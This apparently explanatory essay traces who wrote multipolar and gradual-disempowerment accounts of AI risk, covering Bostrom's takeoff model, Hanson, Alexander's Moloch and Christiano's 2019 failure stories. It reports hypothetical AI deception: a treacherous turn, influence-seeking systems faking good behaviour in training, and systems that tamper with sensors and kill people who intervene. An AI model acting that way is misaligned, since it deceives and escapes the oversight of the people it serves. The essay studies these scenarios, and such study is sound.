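# Who wrote the multipolar and gradual-disempowerment accounts of AI risk, and when

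## The early picture of AI catastrophe and the question of who left it

Researchers on catastrophic AI risk study how artificial intelligence could kill most people or permanently end human control of the future. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) recounts that Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines might one day take control, and traces the modern version of this worry to essays Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the 2000s and a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For years, in the standard story, a single AI system with goals nobody intended quickly became far more powerful than everyone else and took over. Between 2019 and 2025, several authors published other stories. In some, many AI systems compete and none wins. In others, people gradually lose influence as AI replaces them, or a small group of humans uses AI to seize power. The question is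 who wrote these newer stories, and whether those writers had ever believed the older one.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A discontinuity is a sudden jump in ability far above the earlier trend. Progress without one is continuous, but it can still be very fast. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. If an actor gets that lead and uses it, the future is unipolar. In a multipolar future, many actors, each with powerful AI, hold power.

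### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom (2014), then director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, gave the early picture its fullest form in *Superintelligence*. He began with the speed of takeoff, the period that starts when a machine matches an ordinary human adult in intellect and ends when it vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Fast takeoffs last minutes, hours or days, moderate ones months or years, and slow ones decades or centuries.

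Other writers have since redefined these terms. Slow takeoff has come to mean one in which weaker AI systems transform the world before the strongest ones arrive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this testable by asking whether world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Fast takeoff means one that fails this test, or one that lasts months or less. A five-year takeoff is much too quick to be slow on Bostrom's scale but may still pass Christiano's test, so two people who both expect a slow takeoff can disagree about its length by a century.

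Bostrom thought a slow takeoff, as he defined it, was improbable. He reasoned from the premise that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort put into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. That effort stays roughly constant while humans supply it. Past a point he called the crossover, the system supplies most of the effort, so each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

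Bostrom illustrates this with a numerical model in which I is the system's ability, c is the constant effort from outside, and resistance falls as 1/I. With outside effort alone, dI/dt = cI, so ability grows exponentially, here doubling every eighteen months. With the system's own effort added, dI/dt = (c + I)I. Starting from the crossover, where I = c, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and ability has grown a thousandfold just before month eighteen, when the formula reaches infinity. Bostrom noted that physical limits would slow growth before then, and he offered the model only as an illustration. On the same equations, even a short lead matters a great deal, since a rival six months behind would have grown less than fourfold by the time the leader had grown a thousandfold.

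Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the satellite launcher, and found that the leading country was roughly one to sixty months ahead of the next. Those gaps are longer than a fast takeoff on his scale, which takes days, so the leader would finish before anyone else started. They are shorter than a slow takeoff, which takes decades, so several projects would go through it side by side. A takeoff of intermediate length could go either way. In his example, takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to superintelligence, and the second project trails by six months. Both projects are in takeoff at the same time, but when the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover. The leader can then disable its competitors and keep control permanently.

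To argue what such a system would want, Bostrom used two theses from his earlier paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine need not be kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same things along the way, such as resources and their own survival. John Danaher explained how these fit together on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). The first superintelligence may be able to shape the whole future. Its goals could easily be alien to ours, and it would probably have reason to gather resources without limit. Humans depend on resources and are made of them, so it could have both the power and the reason to act in ways that lead to human extinction.

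Bostrom argued that an AI's good behaviour in laboratory tests would prove little about its safety, because a weak AI with bad goals does best by behaving well until it is strong enough that opposition no longer matters. He called this the treacherous turn. Danaher found the argument plausible but saw a problem with it, since it seems to imply that no amount of reassuring evidence could rule out the danger. On that reasoning, a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding.

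Bostrom was less confident in this account than people sometimes suppose. In the preface he wrote that many of the book's points were probably wrong, and he concluded that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, kept both hedges in a formal reconstruction, treating the intelligence explosion as a serious possibility and catastrophe as a plausible default if it happens. Bostrom also gave a chapter to multipolar outcomes, but his main argument relies on a single dominant system, and that is the part readers took away.

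### What later arguments dropped

Five years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Adamczewski (2019) analysed how the case for worrying about AI had changed, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He wrote the analysis in February 2019 while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's centre, and published it that May. He found three features in the argument of *Superintelligence*: misalignment is the source of the danger, ability jumps discontinuously, and existential catastrophe is therefore likely.

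In this reading, the discontinuity lets one system pull far enough ahead to dominate. It also rules out fixing misalignment by trial and error, because there is no series of slightly weaker systems to learn from. And it makes the treacherous turn believable. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained in a comment under Adamczewski's post that without a jump, we would presumably watch less capable systems try to deceive us and fail.

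Adamczewski then sorted the newer arguments by which parts of the old one they dropped. Christiano and Katja Grace, who studies the history and pace of AI progress, dropped the discontinuity but kept misalignment. In their version, AI systems with the wrong goals gradually spread through the economy, and human values fade from prominence. Adamczewski thought they had left open whether this counted as an existential risk. Other writers dropped misalignment too. They worried that people would misuse AI, that AI would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode what people value. None of these risks depends on a discontinuity, and Adamczewski judged that they rarely reach existential scale. He also complained that the newer arguments were generally much less detailed than the old one, which was true in early 2019.

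AI could remain dangerous without a discontinuity because a decisive strategic advantage requires the strongest AI to be far ahead of the second strongest, while a slow loss of control only requires AI to be far ahead of humans. If ten companies had equally capable systems, each better than any person at running a business, drafting a law or winning an argument, none would have a decisive advantage, since the other nine could check it. But if all ten systems had goals slightly different from those their owners intended, the systems would still determine the future. Shah drew the distinction in nearly these terms, and much of the later literature relies on it.

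Shah also asked why, if the change is gradual, people would not notice the misalignment early and fix it. He wasn't convinced that they would fix it, because early systems might be visibly misaligned and hard to repair yet "aligned enough" to be useful, so people would go on using them. Another commenter imagined decades of worsening accidents, each deepening a political quarrel about what to do.

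Gradual progress may not rule out a single winner, so an author's view of takeoff may not be enough to classify their account.

 

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, described and argued against the common view that a gradual takeoff spreads power among many projects, with coalitions checking whoever is in front. He later explained an important flaw in his argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Bostrom's year-long example makes a similar point. The growth curve in his model is smooth, but it must be fast after the crossover. Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, clearly distinguished the sudden emergence of human-level AI from a gradual emergence with an "explosive aftermath", and judged the sudden emergence less likely.

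### The hypothesis and how to test it

The hypothesis is that people put misalignment first because they expected a fast takeoff. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a fast takeoff leaves little time to solve the control problem unless somebody has solved it beforehand. On this reasoning, it makes sense to work on the technical problem now and leave the politics alone. If takeoff is slow, politics matters again. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that a slow takeoff leaves time to prepare, and that the outcome then depends mostly on ordinary competition among many actors, with no single point of control.

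Research on the history of technology gives the hypothesis some support. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found that technologies rarely advance by more than about ten years of past progress at once. It judged the arguments that AI would be an exception uncompelling, though not decisively so. It also concluded that how important it is to plan for a decisive advantage depends on how likely a discontinuity is. Someone who accepted this and came to doubt that AI would advance discontinuously would have a reason to look for other dangers.

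If the hypothesis is right, the other stories should come from people who never expected a fast takeoff or who stopped expecting one. There are already reasons to doubt this simple version. Christiano and Grace kept misalignment central to their accounts without assuming a sudden jump. One reader of Adamczewski's post had the impression that a large portion of the people moved by the old argument put the probability of a jump below 50%, but prepared for it anyway because the stakes were so high. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes the shift in arguments as a loss of confidence in one kind of takeoff that left the basic assumptions intact. The assumption of a single dominant AI also did not always come from a view about speed. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) says most AI discourse until recently assumed one, sometimes because of a sudden takeoff and sometimes only implicitly.

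People who expect rapid AI progress can also worry about people concentrating power. In a 2026 interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised, Kokotajlo argued that superintelligence is only a few years away and proposed a plan meant partly to keep a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

Three patterns could turn up among the authors. A steady gradualist had worked publicly on catastrophic AI risk for at least five years before the story and had never expected a fast takeoff. An author who changed their mind had been in the field just as long, but had once expected one. A newcomer had published a first work on catastrophic AI risk less than five years before. (One reader of Adamczewski's post suspected that the field had simply let more kinds of people in.)

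To call someone a steady gradualist, we need dated statements from well before their story of gradual failure, and no earlier statement pointing the other way. Comments in old discussion threads are often the best source. In *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on decisive advantage, Christiano commented that very fast change would produce such an advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Otherwise he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, and he thought abrupt change was not too likely. He wrote this more than four years before his best-known story of gradual failure.

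Showing that an author changed their mind requires two dated statements from before the story, an earlier one expecting a fast takeoff and a later one expecting something slower. A statement made afterwards can't explain why the author wrote the story. An explicit retraction is stronger evidence. Kokotajlo's review of his own post is an example, though he retracted an argument rather than his whole view.

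For newcomers, the evidence is their publication record, which is limited evidence. A newcomer who never expected a fast takeoff technically fits the hypothesis. But a scholar of coups may write about AI-enabled coups because coups are their field, and might have written the same paper under any view of takeoff. A newcomer's account should count as support only if it depends on gradual progress or the author says that it does.

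Many authors left no statement, and their silence does not show what they believed. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, in 2020 there was very little writing on existential accidents beyond Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, and few sceptical experts had written point-by-point accounts of their disagreements. Much of the argument took place in private drafts and conversations. Bostrom's acknowledgments thank Christiano, Grace, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson for discussions, which shows that they talked to him but not that they agreed. Somebody who published nothing on takeoff in 2014 may have thought the fast version too obvious to mention, doubted it but seen no point in a public quarrel, or had no opinion.

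If an author made no dated statement on takeoff, their early view is unknown, and they belong with neither the steady gradualists nor the converts. Treating silence as gradualism could overstate the number of steady gradualists, and treating it as agreement with Bostrom would turn the same people into converts once they published a different view.

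## Multipolar stories written before 2019

Several dated statements from the early debates describe competition gradually taking control of the future away from humans. Hanson wrote about the economics of machine minds in 1994. In 2001, thirteen years before *Superintelligence*, Bostrom circulated a draft about a gradual loss of everything people value. So if writers turned towards multipolar stories after 2019, the change was mostly in what people paid attention to.

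### Wages once machines can do every job

Hanson's early work was about uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains. His later paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* covered any machine that can do a person's job. He wrote it at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1998 or later.

In Hanson's account, machines help workers at first. When a computer does one job well, the other jobs become more valuable, so wages rise while computers do only a few jobs. As computers get cheaper they take over more jobs, until a firm can buy a machine to do whatever a worker does and has no reason to pay the worker more than the machine costs. He assumed that the price of computers halves every two years, and wages would fall with it, possibly below what a person needs to live on.

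Growth speeds up at the same time. In Hanson's simplest model, output grows at the rate

(a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, h is the growth of the human population, and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. The weights α, β and γ measure how much output depends on labour, on ordinary capital and on computers. Hanson set a at 1%, h at 1.5% and the weights at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02. His halving of prices every two years makes p about 35%. Output then grows 4.3% a year and doubles every sixteen years. Once machines can do the workers' jobs, labour's weight moves over to computers, so α becomes 0 and γ becomes 0.27. Growth jumps to 45% a year, and output doubles every eighteen months. The supply of labour used to grow only as fast as the population, and now it grows as fast as the economy can build machines.

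Nobody seizes power in this story, and machine intelligence has no single arrival date because computers take over jobs one after another. The takeoff is slow by Christiano's test, since output growing at 45% a year never doubles within a single year, but it would not feel slow to anyone living through it. The story is also hard to call a disaster, because Hanson pointed out that people who kept a constant share of the capital could see their incomes rise quickly even while wages collapsed. He defended the growth figures partly with an earlier projection from historical trends, in which the economy moved to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. That did not happen, though he had said the uncertainty was large.

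Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 before thousands of blog readers, according to Astral Codex Ten. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades and each invention helping with the next. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had roughly human-like AI, it would take between a few hours and a few years to reach superintelligence, depending on when one starts counting. If Hanson was right, no single project would get far enough ahead to take over. He became perhaps the best-known advocate of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

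### Selection against what people value

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) tells a darker story, driven by natural selection. It assumes that technology keeps improving without a sudden catastrophe. Some people upload themselves and make copies. Engineers learn to separate the parts of a mind, and uploads start buying the abilities they need, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking can continue, but they are less efficient than their competitors and lose ground to them. The process could end in a rich, technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it. In a second scenario, the workers stay conscious, but the fittest do only repetitive work, and play, love and art disappear.

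Bostrom argued that nothing like this has happened so far because humans reproduce slowly and mostly don't try to have as many children as possible. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their population might double in days. Even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light gains resources only at a rate proportional to t², while a population can grow as eᵗ, so average income would fall to subsistence. In this story, the technology leading up to uploading arrives gradually, but the changes after it could be very quick.

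Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that people who value a human way of life would spend money to preserve it. More productive agents might steal from them or capture their governments, their own values or their descendants' values might drift, and each person might leave the cost of preservation to everyone else. A government could tax the outsourcing of thought, but then its economy would fall behind those of governments that didn't. Bostrom concluded that if selection does lead this way by default, only a singleton could stop it. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the top, such as a world government, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that enforces itself. He acknowledged that a singleton has its own dangers, such as permanent global oppression.

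In this paper Bostrom mentioned self-improving AI with badly chosen goals only as one item in a list of sudden catastrophes. He published this detailed multipolar story ten years before he published the most famous unipolar one.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Sotala (2012) took up the outsourcing scenario and added a version about competing AI systems. If nobody can regulate AI development, systems that respect human life and property may lose to systems that don't, and the winners would break up human settlements for raw materials. Sotala compared the winners to Spiegelman's monsters, strands of RNA that shed their genes in the laboratory because shorter strands copy themselves faster.

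Bostrom returned to the subject in the eleventh chapter of *Superintelligence*, beginning with a scenario like Hanson's. He assumed that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly in a world with secure property rights and little regulation. Wages fall to the cost of the substitutes and capital earns all the income, so people who own capital become very rich. If newly created minds can draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until the pool runs short, but this need not happen if each new mind has to live on what its parents give it. The online reading group spent one week on the chapter's first part and another, *Superintelligence 18*, on its middle part.

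### Races and traps

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model in 2016 in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a team can go faster by skimping on safety. Suppose two equally able teams could each finish a month sooner by skipping a round of tests. If both skip or neither does, each has an even chance of winning, but a team that skips alone wins. As long as both care more about winning than about the added risk of an accident, both skip, and the winner's system has missed a round of tests. Andrew Critch later described the same mechanism in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), writing that a company that tries to hold on to its safety standards falls behind.

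This story is about competition, but it ends in the older kind of catastrophe, caused by a single unsafe AI. The teams cut corners on safety because they expect the first system to be so powerful that coming second is worth little, which fits a fast takeoff better than a slow one.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, described a much more general problem, which he called a multipolar trap, in *Meditations on Moloch*, published on 30 July 2014. People compete for one thing, and somebody finds they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who give it up prosper and the rest drop out, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead.

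One of Alexander's examples is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia. If it treats its workers too badly, they will leave, and if its coffee gets too bad, customers will stop buying it. But if somebody invents a robot that picks coffee better and more cheaply, the plantation no longer needs its workers, and competition no longer gives it any reason to care about them. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits on how far anyone can push people, the need to please customers and voters, and people's ability to coordinate hold such traps back, but that technology could wear down all four.

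Alexander thought this might end in either Yudkowsky's single AI pursuing a worthless goal or Hanson's economy of uploads, who would edit away their own human traits to stay competitive. His way out was a single superintelligence with human values, strong enough to suppress all competition permanently. He thought this possible because he accepted Bostrom's argument about a fast takeoff. He expected disaster if many systems were likely to improve at once, so the essay treats a fast takeoff as humanity's best hope.

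Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objected that Alexander was too pessimistic and seemed to assume that everyone is completely selfish, when assuming they are 95% selfish would change the result. *Moloch*, a post by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that competition might reward several things together. For example, a politician who needs both a good image and some real achievements can't sacrifice all the achievements for image. The post also noted that technology spreads information, so a plantation that poisoned its customers would probably get caught.

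### Trade with no human buyer

Alexander raised the idea of an "ascended economy" in May 2016, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of *Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a world of uploads. He developed it in *Ascended Economy?*, on the same blog, with the example of a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, because each replacement raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its customers become other automated companies, until eventually no person wants anything the company does.

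In Alexander's simplest case, one firm buys steel and makes mining robots, and another buys mining robots and makes steel. He gave no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build, sells for 12 tonnes, and produces 15 tonnes before it wears out. A steel firm with 100 robots makes 1,500 tonnes and spends it all on 125 new robots. The robot maker uses 1,250 tonnes to build them and has 250 left to enlarge its factory. Both firms have made a profit and grown by a quarter. After ten such rounds, the steel firm has about 930 robots. An economist would record rapid growth, although nobody has bought any consumer goods. The loop stops when the firms run out of ore or energy, or when somebody stops them.

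Alexander was unsure whether a whole economy could work like this. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on. A closed loop could therefore form only by accident or if somebody rich wanted one. Algorithms have caused accidents before, as when two pricing algorithms pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. He also imagined a chain of a hundred companies between a mine and its final customers, each slightly misreading what the next one wants, so that the mine ends up serving nobody.

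Alexander worried more about losing control of companies than about loops. He thought automated companies could make people rich for a while, particularly if governments gave every citizen shares. But companies already look for ways around rules that cost them money, and a superintelligent company would be much better at finding them. He imagined a taxi service like Uber that exists only as software and pays anyone who lends it computing power, so a government could arrest the programmer but would have no office to close.

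One reader replied that the economy would still have human customers, because even if almost everyone became obsolete, the few million people who owned the first AI systems would be enormously wealthy. The reader added that AI could take over only as fast as people put it in charge. Alexander's argument partly supports this, since he reasoned that machines with their own goals would be only as powerful as their share of the money. The disagreement is about whether owners can still steer a company when they can't follow what it is doing.

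Alexander ended by saying he didn't expect any of this to happen, because he thought superintelligence would "explode while still in the lab" before anyone could build an economy around it. The ascended economy was his guess at what would follow from Hanson's assumptions of fast economic growth and no early intelligence explosion, but without the uploads. Even so, his 2016 piece is the closest forerunner of Critch's production web, a 2021 story that credits Alexander.

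### Why these texts did not set the agenda

Grace tried to turn these stories into a research programme. Grace (2015), in *Event*, announced a workshop with Hanson on multipolar scenarios for 26 January of that year. The result, AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, has dozens of questions, including whether human owners of capital could keep control of it while much faster minds lived through the equivalent of ages, and whether evolutionary dynamics could bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. Grace (2015), in *Multipolar research questions*, offered the list as inspiration to people applying for new grants. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 grant program* lists $6.5 million for 37 researchers. AI Impacts was among the recipients, but for a broader project on when AI would match humans and what would follow. The Future of Humanity Institute's project on Moloch had not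 started when its researcher posted a request for suggestions, and the post says only that the institute "may try to do some research".

None of these authors explained why the subject stayed small, but their texts suggest some reasons. I think the most important is that the remedy led readers back to the older problem of aligning a single AI. If only a singleton can stop destructive competition, and a superintelligent AI is the most likely singleton, then the most useful thing to do is to make sure that the first superintelligence has good goals. Bostrom's argument in 2004 allowed for other singletons, but Alexander drew this conclusion in *Meditations on Moloch* in 2014.

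AI Impacts recorded a common view that a multipolar future would be better in the long run than domination by one unfriendly AI, and proposed research to check this. Hanson, who had done the most to work out what a multipolar future would be like, did not present it as a catastrophe.

Another weakness was the dependence on uploads. Hanson expected the first human-level AI to be a copied brain, and Bostrom's 2004 scenarios also relied on copied brains. Machine learning then advanced much faster than brain uploading, which, according to Astral Codex Ten, probably made Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. In 2018, Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* presented a version of gradualism that worked for machine learning, revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones.

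## Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019)

On 17 March 2019 Christiano published *What failure looks like* on LessWrong, a forum where researchers argue about AI risk. He was then working at OpenAI on ways to train AI systems to do what people want. He wrote that failure would probably look different from the familiar picture of catastrophe, in which one malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. In the post he told a story in two parts about a world that fails to solve "intent alignment", the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want.

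### Getting what you measure

Part I begins with a campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Advising Bob on whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the advice helped him. Machine learning mostly consists of trying many things and doing more of what works, so Christiano expected it to improve persuasion much faster than advice. He saw the same gap between reducing reported crime and reducing actual crime.

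Suppose a city judges its policing system by how many burglaries people report. In this invented example, the city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 800. Better patrols would prevent 100 burglaries and reduce reports to 720. A longer reporting form would prevent none, but it would reduce reports to 600 by putting off a quarter of the victims who would otherwise report, so a system that searches widely for ways to lower the number will find it.

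People notice tricks like this and fix the measure, which works for a while. As the economy gets more complex, the fixing becomes too hard for people, so they hand it to other systems that also optimize for something measurable. Companies that used to make money by serving customers find that manipulating them and capturing regulators is more profitable. Investors who want to do some good with their profits end up with advisers who merely convince them that they are doing it.

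In this scenario, people get richer for a while, and thoughtful people never agree on whether things have gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. In the end, human values are one weak influence on the future among many. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper".

### Systems that want influence

Part II is about how training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence. Training searches through a huge number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking system that understands its situation will do its job well, because good scores get it put to use. Training therefore keeps it, just as it keeps a system that simply wants to do the job. Christiano later gave the example of a system that wants paperclips in the very long run and survives training because it reasons that it should score well now to get paperclips later.

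Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its makers intended is a narrow target. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce one with roughly the right goals before any system is clever enough to fake them. He thought influence-seeking was very plausible by default. He also thought it possible, though less likely, that training would produce it almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

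Such systems are hard to get rid of once they exist. If people give more power to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get power. People could use other AI systems as guards, but the same training could make the guards seek influence too. At first the influence-seekers mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, perhaps an automated company that disappears with the money. If people are good at stopping the small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into a serious response.

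Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. Influence-seeking systems then gain more by defecting than by cooperating. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster causes the first failures, which lead to others. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". He also described a quiet version, in which military leaders give an order and it is ignored.

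### How many systems, and how much time

Both parts are multipolar. In Part I, millions of systems work for different companies and governments, and none of them dominates. Part II ends with many influence-seeking systems in power, whereas Bostrom's story ends with one.

Both parts are also about misalignment. In Part I people train systems on the wrong goals, and in Part II training produces goals that nobody chose. Part II is close to Bostrom's argument in other ways too. In a comment, Kokotajlo matched its steps to Bostrom's treacherous turn, and another reader described it as the treacherous turn happening piecemeal across society.

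As Christiano told it, the story needs a slow takeoff, because companies, police forces and armies must have time to adopt AI widely before the strongest systems arrive. Part I depends on this more, since it describes institutions handing over their decisions one at a time, while the mechanism in Part II could work at any speed. Christiano wrote that he would expect something closer to the stereotypical AI catastrophe if takeoff were fast enough, with the same basic problems arising inside one AI lab. He also thought faster progress made both parts worse, and that he would be scared even with several years to prepare.

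In the comments under the post, Christiano conceded that Part I was misleading because it can easily sound as if it takes decades. He expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an explosion of technological progress, so the loss of control might look brief to an onlooker. If somebody has built a Dyson sphere (a structure that captures a star's energy) by 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049. He described the period before the explosion because it was people's last chance to act.

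### What the first readers objected to

He made that concession to Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2016 race model. Shulman complained that the post misled readers into thinking that its scenarios involved no robot armies seizing control of the world. An article in Vox had just described Part I as human irrelevance rather than extinction. Shulman pointed out that AI ends up controlling military force in both scenarios. Christiano agreed about Part II and admitted that his phrase "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement.

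Christiano disagreed about Part I. He thought developers could probably stop their systems from killing people by rewarding actions that lead to videos people find acceptable, but that the videos would still look fine when society had gone badly wrong. Shulman responded by quoting Christiano's earlier warning that a system trained this way might tamper with the camera. Christiano replied that he expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the most likely failures were near misses in which people had already dealt with crude tricks such as camera tampering.

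Shulman thought such in-between cases were unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to fix the rest, and if they couldn't, they would lose nearly everything. He could imagine one exception, a patchwork world in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's stay under human control.

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to the forum, doubted that one story could cover most of the risk. One of his alternatives starts out multipolar, with automated companies merging more easily than human ones because AI systems can adopt the same goals. Some countries might forbid this, but others would allow it in order to get ahead, until one AI ran a whole economy, gained a decisive advantage and turned on everyone. Dai also thought the stereotyped catastrophe was still quite plausible if a lot of computing hardware already existed when somebody made the last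 discovery needed for advanced AI. Christiano treated both as factors that would make his story worse. Dai also worried that readers would remember a vivid story as the main thing to fear.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, asked why the systems would ever defect together. He argued that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might police each other. He added that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, but that doesn't make it likely. Dai answered that many Chinese commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without any strong agreement. Ngo later reread the post, found it too vague about what the failing systems would be doing, and lowered his confidence in the scenario.

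Christiano's second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (April 2021), was more concrete. "Outer" alignment is about whether developers train a system on the right goal, so the story develops Part I and mostly leaves out the influence-seekers. AI systems run factories, design new ones and invest in the companies that own them, while other AI systems audit the books. People correct the training whenever they find a problem. Eventually the systems seize the sensors that people rely on, feed them good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. This ending is much closer to what Shulman had asked for. In an opening note, Christiano warned that he had made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. The story came out a week after Critch's production web, while he and Critch were disputing how much such failures are about alignment.

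### What he had written by 2014

Christiano was already an insider when he wrote the 2019 post. In 2013 he co-wrote a technical paper on logic with Yudkowsky and two others for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded to work on AI risk. Without that paper, Christiano would fall two months short of the five years that make an author a long-standing insider, counting from his first essay on who would control the future after human-level AI.

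In that essay, *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (14 May 2014), Christiano asked why rich people today don't stay in control forever. Capital earns about 30% of world output and wages make up most of the rest, so someone who owns 1% of the world's capital collects only 0.3% of output. Governments tax the owner, who eventually dies and leaves the capital to people with different values. Machines would remove most of these losses. An owner of 1% of the capital would also own about 1% of the machine workers, collect their earnings, and be able to build successors with exactly the same values. Whoever held resources when such machines arrived might hold them for a very long time, and some of those holders might be machines with alien values. Christiano already described this as the world ending in a "whimper" rather than a "bang", terms he took from Bostrom.

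The next essay was *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014). A bibliography dates its appearance on Christiano's blog, Rational Altruist, to 23 August 2014, while the copy on the Effective Altruism website is dated 23 August 2013. The correct year is 2014, because Christiano mentions that "Humans Need Not Apply" had recently been making the rounds, and the video of that name came out in August 2014.

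He predicted that growth would speed up at least tenfold, that wages would fall very far, and that human values would stop being the only ones shaping the future. He credited Hanson and Shulman with many of the ideas. To illustrate the third prediction, he imagined PepsiCo controlling 30% of the world's resources and pursuing a corporate mission that no human cares about. He wrote that he would be sad if our descendants pursued uninteresting values that we had given them because those values were easy to specify, which became the central fear of Part I four and a half years later.

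The essay also contains his clearest early statement on takeoff. He wrote that none of the three changes was likely to come in discrete jumps, but he still expected them to be fast. If AI systems could improve themselves as well as people improve them, a doubling of efficiency that took a year would next take six months and then three. He thought the real process would be messier but the conclusion was plausible, and he expected future four-year periods to bring more change than the last 200 years.

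### The four-year test

Christiano set out the full argument in *Takeoff Speeds* on 24 February 2018. He argued that before people build any powerful AI, they will build a slightly worse version that has almost as big an impact. On this view, a slow takeoff brings AI's large effects sooner, because they start before the strongest systems exist.

A takeoff is slow by his test if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Output doubles in four years at about 19% annual growth (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), and in one year at 100% growth. World output has lately grown about 3% a year. Here are two hypothetical paths from that rate, each starting with output of 100.

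| Year | Growth, path A | Output, path A | Growth, path B | Output, path B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 5% | 108 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 10% | 119 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 18% | 140 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 25% | 175 | 4% | 117 |
| 6 | 35% | 237 | 6% | 124 |
| 7 | 60% | 379 | 12% | 139 |
| 8 | 110% | 796 | 150% | 347 |

On both paths, output first doubles within a single year in year 8. On path A, output has already more than doubled over four years, from 108 at the end of year 2 to 237 at the end of year 6, so path A passes the test and the takeoff is slow. On path B, output grows by at most 27% over any four years before year 8, from 109 to 139, so path B fails. Governments have several extraordinary years in which to react on path A, but only one slightly unusual year on path B.

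Steady technical progress can fail the test too. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI may hardly affect world output until it is about to transform everything. Christiano answered with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output.

If human output stays at 100 while AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 and the total goes from 200 to 400. Four years before that year began, AI output was about 1 and the total about 101, so the total had already almost doubled, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the total first doubles within a year when it goes from 150 to 300. The total grew by only half over the four years before that, so this path fails, even though AI improved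 at a constant rate throughout.

Christiano thought the real world would be slower than this model, mainly because people and machines still need each other and because computers take time to build. Even so, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% in 2018 to 40–50%, with almost all of it on worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow. He made this change after the 2019 post, so it can't explain why he wrote it.

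### Grace's parallel case

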